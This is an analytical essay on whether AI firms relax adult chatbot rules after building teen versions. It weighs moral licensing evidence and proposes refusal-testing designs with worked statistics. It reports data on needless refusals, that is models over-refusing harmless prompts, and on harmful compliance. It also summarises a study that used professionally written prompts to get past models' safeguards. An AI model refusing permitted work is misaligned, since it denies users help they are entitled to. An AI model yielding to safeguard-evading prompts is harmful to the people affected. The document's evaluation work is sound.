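*Licensing via Credentials* (2024), a replication of Monin and Miller's work, reports 95% intervals for the two corrected figures. The selection model's interval is 0.06 to 0.29, while PET-PEESE's is −0.26 to 0.16, which includes zero. The two methods make different assumptions about which results are missing, and the studies vary so much that neither correction is very reliable. A small effect seems more likely than none, but it would be a weak basis for predicting what any particular person will do.

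Moral licensing is an even weaker basis for predicting what a company will do. In a typical experiment, one person makes two choices a few minutes apart with little at stake. OpenAI considered adult mode for months while advisers, engineers and investors raised objections, so any passing sense of entitlement had time to fade.

Two extensions of the theory fit companies better. *Licensing via Credentials* cites evidence that people who expect to do something dubious sometimes establish their good character first. A company that planned to relax its rules for adults might build a teen version to do the same. The article also cites evidence that people can feel licensed by the good behaviour of others in their group. A product team might therefore feel freer to relax the adult rules because a safety team has worked hard to protect teenagers.

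### Moral licensing in companies

Ormiston and Wong (2013) predicted that companies that had behaved responsibly would later treat some stakeholders worse, because the earlier conduct gave their leaders moral credit. They expected the link to be stronger under chief executives who made a point of appearing moral. Both predictions held, according to Nealon's account for the University of California.

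The result is a correlation, and moral licensing is only one possible explanation. Large companies attract attention, so both their good works and their misdeeds are more likely to be recorded. A company that expects trouble may also start giving to good causes beforehand, in which case the expected misconduct explains the charity.

*CSR, moral licensing and organizational misconduct*, a later review, uses Volkswagen and Enron as examples. Volkswagen had publicised its efforts to make its cars greener before its misconduct came to light, and Enron's chief executive, Kenneth Lay, was a leading philanthropist before the company collapsed. Both cases were chosen because they ended in scandal. Many companies publish glowing sustainability reports and never commit a large fraud.

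Still, Ormiston and Wong studied decision-makers similar to executives at an AI company, who also decide on behalf of an organisation, over months or years, with money and reputation at stake. Launching a teen version is the sort of public good deed their theory covers.

If protecting teenagers made OpenAI feel licensed to relax other rules, the loosening should not be confined to subjects where teenagers were the reason for the old rule. It could just as well affect harassment or privacy. But GPT-5.2 Instant's scores on hate and harassment fell before OpenAI launched its teen version, and the company's later models became stricter about helping with crime, which licensing would not predict.

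## What evidence would show compensating loosening

Moral licensing could lead an AI company to relax its rules on any subject, whereas teenagers leaving should affect only the rules that existed partly to protect them. The other explanations also make distinct predictions, so the right evidence could tell the explanations apart.

### What each explanation predicts

| Explanation | Timing | Subjects | Reasons | If the age gate fails |
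|---|---|---|---|---|
| The restricted variant causes the relaxation | The relaxation waits for a working age gate | Mainly sexual content and graphic violence | Internal approval depends on the gate | The company restores the old rules |
| The company would have relaxed the rules anyway | The relaxation goes ahead even if the gate is late | Whatever the company already wanted to allow | Plans older than the variant give other reasons | The looser rules stay |
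| A common cause produces both | Developers without a variant relax their rules at about the same time | Wherever users complain or rivals are freer | Complaints and competition | The looser rules stay until the pressure changes |
| The variant makes the general version stricter | The general version tightens after the variant comes out | Emotional attachment, long sessions | Critics or courts point to the teen version | Adults may keep the stricter rules |

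A delay would be stronger evidence of compensating loosening than a launch. A relaxation released a few weeks before an age gate could still be due to the gate, because the company may have known it was coming. But if engineers postponed the gate by three months and the company held back a finished relaxation for the same three months, user complaints and competition could hardly explain the wait. OpenAI's adult mode came close to being such a case, but by the time the gate was running, the company had other reasons to hold the feature back.

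The subjects on which a company loosens its rules can't show whether the restricted version caused the loosening or both had a common cause. Adults complain about refusals in romance and horror writing, so a company that only wanted to please them would also start with sexual and violent content. A test therefore needs to include some developers with no restricted version. If those developers loosen their rules on the same subjects by the same amount, the restricted version probably had little effect.

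If a company tightened its rules for adults after losing its age gate, that would be strong evidence of compensating loosening. Suppose a data-protection regulator ordered OpenAI to stop predicting users' ages, and OpenAI tightened its rules on sexual content for adults within weeks. That would be hard to explain unless the gate had allowed the looser rules. We would learn much less if OpenAI left the adult rules unchanged, because adults who are used to a freedom will object to losing it. Small improvements in a gate would not provide useful evidence either. In the simple model, reducing the share of missed minors from 12% to 5% raises the best adult default only from 0.44 to 0.47, a change too small to detect from a chatbot's answers.

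### A fixed set of prompts

OpenAI's system-card scores are poorly suited to this question because the company changes the prompts and grades each model against its current policy. An outside tester could instead write several hundred prompts, keep them and the grading standard fixed, and send the prompts to several developers' chatbots every month and again within days of each new default model. Testing only in April and July 2026 would have missed a drop in OpenAI's scores on sexual content, which fell in early May and recovered with an update on 28 May.

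Most of the prompts should cover subjects where companies set different rules for teenagers and adults, such as sexual scenes, gore and violent role play. The rest should cover subjects such as fraud and hacking, where a user's age is little reason to change the rules. Each prompt needs a second version in which the user explicitly asks for the mature content, since a company can let adults unlock it without changing the default.

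The tester would send every prompt through an adult's account, a teenager's account, an account of unknown age and the API. Comparing the responses would help show where a change occurs.

| Where refusals fall | Most likely change |
|---|---|
| Adult accounts, teen accounts and the API | The model's training |
| Adult accounts and the API, but not teen accounts | The model's training, with teen settings making up for it |
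| Adult accounts only | A filter or instruction in the app that depends on age |
| Adult and teen accounts, but not the API | A filter or instruction for the whole app |

A company's treatment of accounts of unknown age shows whether it acts on its doubts about users' ages. OpenAI says in *A European youth safety blueprint for AI chatbots* (2026) that it gives a more protective experience to people who use ChatGPT without logging in, and to others whose age it is unsure of. If refusals fell as much for these users as for proven adults, OpenAI couldn't justify the change by saying that teenagers had moved to the restricted version, because it wouldn't know whether teenagers remained in this group.

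The adult account should belong to a verified adult, because OpenAI stops predicting a user's age once they have proved it. The other accounts may change age category when a prediction changes, so the tester should check each account's settings, where OpenAI shows its current category, and record it at every run.

Testers can also test the wrong model by accident. In July 2026 OpenAI introduced GPT-5.5 Instant Mini, a fallback for people who had reached their usage limit on the main model. It wasn't listed in the model menu, so anyone sending hundreds of prompts a day could have been switched to it without noticing. Earlier test prompts may also influence later answers through ChatGPT's memory. Temporary chats avoid this because they don't use memory by default.

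Counting refusals isn't enough to show compensating loosening. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) measured how often 21 open-weight models refused harmless prompts and how often they gave harmful answers to toxic ones. Across more than 7.1 million responses to four sets of prompts, the two error rates had almost no correlation (−0.032).

On one of the four sets, Llama-3-8B refused 11.1% of harmless prompts and gave harmful answers to 0.3% of toxic ones. DeepSeek-R1-7B refused only 0.3% of the harmless prompts but gave harmful answers to 29.7% of the toxic ones. Airavata, a model built for India, did badly on both measures, refusing 40.7% of the harmless prompts and giving harmful answers to 11.7% of the toxic ones.

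A fall in refusals may mean either that a chatbot has stopped rejecting harmless requests or that it has started granting harmful ones, so the tester has to measure both. The individual models studied by Al Hasan and Biswas are enough to show this. Al Hasan and Biswas also conclude that a model's refusal rate provides "essentially no information" about how easily it produces harm, but that is too strong for a sample of 21 models. Despite the millions of responses, the 95% interval for the correlation runs from about −0.46 to 0.41, so a moderate link in either direction is possible.

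Harmful compliance is harder to grade than needless refusal. Al Hasan and Biswas used two language models as judges, and their ratings largely matched on needless refusals but often differed on harmful compliance. People should therefore check at least a sample of the answers, without knowing which company or account each came from.

### A worked example

Suppose that refusals on age-sensitive prompts fall from 70% to 50% at a developer that has launched a restricted variant. Over the same months they fall from 68% to 60% at a developer without one. A *difference-in-differences* compares the two changes:

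(50 − 70) − (60 − 68) = −20 − (−8) = −12 percentage points

The eight-point fall at the second developer serves as an estimate of what would have happened at the first without a variant. This assumes that the two companies' results would otherwise have changed by the same amount, so the tester needs several rounds of results from before the launch to check this. If the companies' results were already diverging, the 12 points may only reflect that earlier trend.

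If each of the four percentages comes from 500 independent prompts, the standard error is

√[(0.70×0.30 + 0.50×0.50 + 0.68×0.32 + 0.60×0.40) / 500] ≈ 0.043

or 4.3 points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, from about −20 to −4. It excludes zero, so chance in the choice of prompts is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

This interval assumes that the 500 prompts are independent. Suppose instead that the tester wrote only 100 prompts and made five slightly different versions of each. Versions of one prompt tend to get the same answer, and if the correlation between them is 0.5, the 500 prompts provide only as much information as about 167 independent ones. The interval then widens to between −27 and +3, which includes zero. Using the same prompts at both dates and for both developers usually narrows the interval, because an unusually easy prompt is easy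 every time.

The prompts on unrelated subjects help check whether the change is specific to age-sensitive subjects. If refusals to help with fraud fall from 80% to 74% at the developer with the variant and from 79% to 75% at the other, the difference-in-differences is −2 points. Something other than age has apparently made the first developer's model slightly more willing to help in general. Subtracting this leaves −10 points for the age-sensitive subjects.

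But the subtraction adds the sampling error of four more percentages. With 500 prompts per percentage, the interval for the −10 runs from about −21 to +1, and the tester would need about 650 per percentage to exclude zero. The subtraction also assumes that the variant has no effect on fraud. If moral licensing had made the company careless about everything, the subtraction would remove part of the effect the tester was looking for. The tester should therefore report the −12 and the −10 separately.

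### Why two developers are not enough

Testing more prompts narrows the interval around −12. With 5,000 prompts behind each percentage, it runs from about −15 to −9, and with 50,000, from about −13 to −11. The tester then knows precisely how differently the two companies behaved, but not why. The company with the restricted variant also had its own training data, managers, lawsuits and release dates. Any of these could account for the 12 points, and more prompts would not separate their effects from the variant's.

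Suppose a developer's refusal rate typically moves about 10 points above or below the industry trend between two rounds of testing, for reasons unrelated to teenagers. The gap between two developers then has a standard deviation of about 14 points, so gaps of up to 28 points in either direction would be unremarkable. To distinguish a 12-point gap from this ordinary variation, the tester would need about seven developers with a variant and seven without, even if every refusal rate were measured exactly.

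There may not be many companies to compare. OpenAI, xAI, Character.AI and Meta have all built or announced separate treatment for minors, and companies without it are becoming scarce. A tester could learn more from the few available by following each through several changes, such as a first age gate, a full teen version and a temporary failure of the gate. If refusals moved in the predicted direction each time, an unrelated cause could explain the pattern only if it had coincided with every change.

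### What existing studies show

The study closest to this design comes from the data company Appen. In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026) sent 726 prompts to one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and Alibaba, and later sent the same prompts to a successor from each company. Twenty-six professional testers had written the prompts to get around the models' safeguards. People who did not know which model had answered rated each response for harm on a five-point scale and marked generic refusals, such as "I can't help with that".

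The percentages below come from the study's counts of ratings, because a few of its printed percentages do not match them.

| Developer | Models | Generic refusals | At least mildly harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o → GPT-5 | 62.8% → 0.4% | 19.2% → 26.6% |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 3.5 → Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12.9% → 1.4% | 10.7% → 19.1% |
| Mistral | Pixtral 12B → Pixtral Large | 2.1% → 0.8% | 62.4% → 54.9% |
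| Alibaba | Qwen VL Plus → Qwen Omni | 31.1% → 40.0% | 38.6% → 33.9% |

OpenAI's and Anthropic's newer models both refused far less often and gave more answers that raters considered harmful. A common cause would produce this sort of parallel change, and complaints about needless refusals are an obvious candidate. But Mistral's and Alibaba's newer models were less harmful, and Alibaba's also refused more, so whatever caused the change at OpenAI and Anthropic did not have the same effect across the industry.

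The study cannot test restricted variants because OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, a month before Altman announced that it would separate teenagers from adults and five months before the general rollout of age prediction. The subjects it covered, which were illegal activity, disinformation and unethical behaviour, would also serve better as the unrelated subjects in the proposed test. Ford and colleagues sent single prompts through the companies' APIs, where no age gate applies.

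The study's poor fit is also useful, because it shows how much two developers can diverge when neither has a teen version. Comparing OpenAI with Anthropic gives a difference-in-differences of −51 points for generic refusals. If OpenAI had launched ChatGPT for Teens between the two rounds, that figure would have looked like overwhelming evidence of compensating loosening.

The same comparison gives a difference of only about one point for answers rated at least mildly harmful. OpenAI had evidently replaced most blunt refusals with other, mostly harmless replies. The share of ratings in the two most harmful categories fell from 9.4% for GPT-4o to 5.5% for GPT-5. A tester would therefore have concluded that OpenAI had loosened the model dramatically or made it safer, depending on whether they counted only refusals or only serious harm.

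The four changes in refusal rates have a standard deviation of about 32 points, three times the figure assumed earlier. With that much variation, a tester would need dozens of developers to detect an effect of 12 points. Changes between monthly tests should usually be smaller than those between GPT-4o and GPT-5, which were released more than a year apart, but probably not small enough for two developers to be enough.

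The study also has at most 363 independent prompt ideas, because half of its 726 prompts are text-only versions of the other half, which combine text with an image. Different groups of people rated the two rounds, 17 in the first and 12 in the second. If the second group was stricter, every company's later model would look somewhat worse. Comparing companies removes that bias only if the raters were equally strict with all of them.

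Al Hasan and Biswas offer evidence about how much models normally change between versions. From Llama-2-7B to Llama-3.1-8B, for example, the rate of needless refusals rose only from 6.6% to 8.6% on one set of prompts, while compliance with harmful requests stayed below 0.12%. However, they tested neither ChatGPT nor Claude, and their prompts mostly concern hate speech, social groups and harmless requests that sound dangerous.

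OpenAI's fall from 62.8% to 0.4% shows that model families aren't always this steady, so a sudden change after the launch of a teen version would deserve less attention than if they usually were. The two studies used different prompts, and a company that runs a popular chatbot may respond to complaints more readily than one that publishes models for others to adapt.

### Claude as a comparison case

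Anthropic would be a good comparison company because it has a popular chatbot but no restricted teen version whose launch could have led it to relax the rules for everyone else. Successive versions of its *Consumer Terms of Service* require users to be at least 18, so the Claude app appears to have been for adults only throughout the period of interest.

However, Anthropic does have an age gate. According to its help page *Age assurance on Claude*, from May 2026, people confirm that they are 18 or over when they sign up. The company disables accounts that show signs of belonging to a minor, and their owners can recover them by proving their age through Yoti, an outside verification service. Excluding minors changes the audience of the general version just as moving them to a teen version does. If Anthropic's gate improved during 2026, the best default for Claude's remaining users would have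 risen too, and a comparison with Claude would understate the effect of OpenAI's gate.

A comparison with Claude can help show whether building a teen version leads a company to loosen its rules more than excluding minors would, which is close to the definition of excess loosening. The comparison is less useful for measuring the separation effect, because Anthropic has tried to keep minors off Claude from the start.

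The comparison also covers only the app. Anthropic lets businesses build products for minors on its models, subject to extra guidelines, so it may have to think about children when it trains those models. It also bans erotica for everyone. If Claude already refuses nearly every explicit request, its refusal rate can hardly rise and is unlikely to fall, whatever happens elsewhere in the industry. Prompts asking for violent fiction, flirtation or swearing would be a better test.

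### The later start in the EU

Comparing regions within one company would avoid many of the differences between companies. When OpenAI began the general rollout of age prediction on 20 January 2026, it promised to bring the system to the EU "in the coming weeks". In its European blueprint, which OpenAI's *Advancing youth safety and wellbeing in EMEA* (2026) dates to 5 May, the company still wrote that age prediction "will come to the EU soon". So for at least fifteen weeks, adults in the EU used ChatGPT without the age gate that applied elsewhere.

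If the gate led OpenAI to relax its rules, refusals for adults should have fallen first outside the EU and later inside it. This looks like a good natural experiment. OpenAI had the same managers and faced the same lawsuits while serving both groups, and the EU delay came from "regional requirements" rather than from anything European adults had asked ChatGPT to write.

A difference-in-differences comparison between a region with age prediction and a region without it fails if both regions use the same model. Suppose OpenAI decided in February that age prediction was working well enough to train a more permissive model, and released that model everywhere on the same day. The refusal rate might fall from 70% to 50% in both regions. The difference-in-differences estimate would be zero, even though age prediction had caused the entire fall.

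OpenAI seems to release its main chat models in all regions at once. It wrote that the rollout of GPT-6 in October 2026 "starts globally today". A regional comparison could therefore detect a change in a filter or a setting tied to predicted age, but it would miss a change in training. Training accounts for most of the change in how ChatGPT's default models behaved in the spring of 2026.

The comparison would work better for a separate feature, because OpenAI sometimes holds features back in Europe. Computer History, an optional record of what a user does on their computer, reached the European Economic Area a week after its August launch elsewhere. If OpenAI revived adult mode and released it country by country as the age gate arrived, the order in which countries received it would be useful evidence.

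It may already be too late to study 2026 in this way. OpenAI's help page mentions an exemption from age prediction for people in Italy who verify their age, so the system has apparently reached at least that country. But the company's release notes from late June to the end of October give no starting date for the EU. They don't mention the launch of ChatGPT for Teens either, so the omission is weak evidence about when prediction began. OpenAI has since replaced that spring's default models, and nobody can now send new prompts to the app as it was in March. A researcher would need answers that someone saved at the time from adult accounts in both regions.

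### Documents that could settle the question

Internal documents could show more directly than any set of test prompts what would have happened without a restricted version. The most convincing documents would record two decisions on the same proposal. Suppose a company rejects a more permissive setting for violent fiction in a November launch memo because too many minors would see it, then approves the same setting in a February memo because age prediction is now running. If nothing else important had changed, the memos would establish a causal link for that rule, even though they came from a single company.

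A memo approving looser rules for the general version before anyone had planned a teen version would be strong evidence against compensating loosening. So would a plan to loosen the rules whether or not the age gate was ready. If staff were told to present an already settled change as a benefit of teen safety, that would prove the public reason was a pretext, but not that the teen version had played no part in the decision.

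Risk assessments would help to distinguish excess loosening from loosening justified by moving minors to a restricted version. A careful assessment would include an estimate of how many minors the age gate misses and an analysis of how the new rule might harm adults. If the company assumed a perfect gate or considered only teenagers, that would suggest it had loosened the rule more than moving minors could justify.

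Some of this material may emerge in Europe. On 31 August 2026 the EU added ChatGPT to its list of very large online services, making it the first AI chatbot on the list, according to The Straits Times' *ChatGPT becomes first AI chatbot to face tougher EU rules* (2026). OpenAI got four months to comply with the strictest part of the Digital Services Act, which requires it to assess and reduce risks, including those to users' well-being. The assessment could show which protections OpenAI relies on for minors and what it allows adults as a result. It might also lead OpenAI to tighten ChatGPT only in Europe, which would complicate later comparisons between regions.

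Lawsuits can reveal more candid documents, as the New Mexico case against Meta did, but the selection is biased. Each side picks the documents that help it, and the subject of the case limits what the other side has to hand over. Many of the suits against OpenAI concern suicide and self-harm, where the rules for teenagers and adults differ least. These suits may produce many documents but none about sexual content or violent fiction, where a restricted version would give the company the most reason to loosen the general version's rules.

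### What developers could publish

Developers could answer much of the question without waiting for a court case. They could keep one set of test prompts unchanged for years, publish its size, and grade every new default model on it by the same standard. If they had to replace the prompts or the grader, they could score several older models on the new test so that the old and new results could be compared. OpenAI already retests one or two earlier models in each system card, so this would not be a large step.

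Engineers may start training models to pass a fixed test, but an outside body could guard against this by keeping half of the prompts secret. Newer models may also score so well that the test no longer helps engineers improve them. This matters less for detecting loosening, because even if every model has scored 99%, the test can still detect a later model's drop to 93%.

The company could show how far the versions differ by sending the same prompts to adult, teen and unknown-age accounts, with all filters running, and publishing the scores for each group. It could also publish its age gate's error rates, with the date they were measured and separate figures for 13-year-olds and 17-year-olds. Readers could then see whether the age gate had improved when the adult version became looser.

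Companies could also give a reason for each change to their rules. A short, dated entry could state the subject, whether the company changed the written rule, the model's training or a filter, and whether approval depended on protections for minors. A company might leave out an awkward reason or write a flattering one, but lawyers, regulators and former employees could later compare the entry with the company's internal documents from the time.
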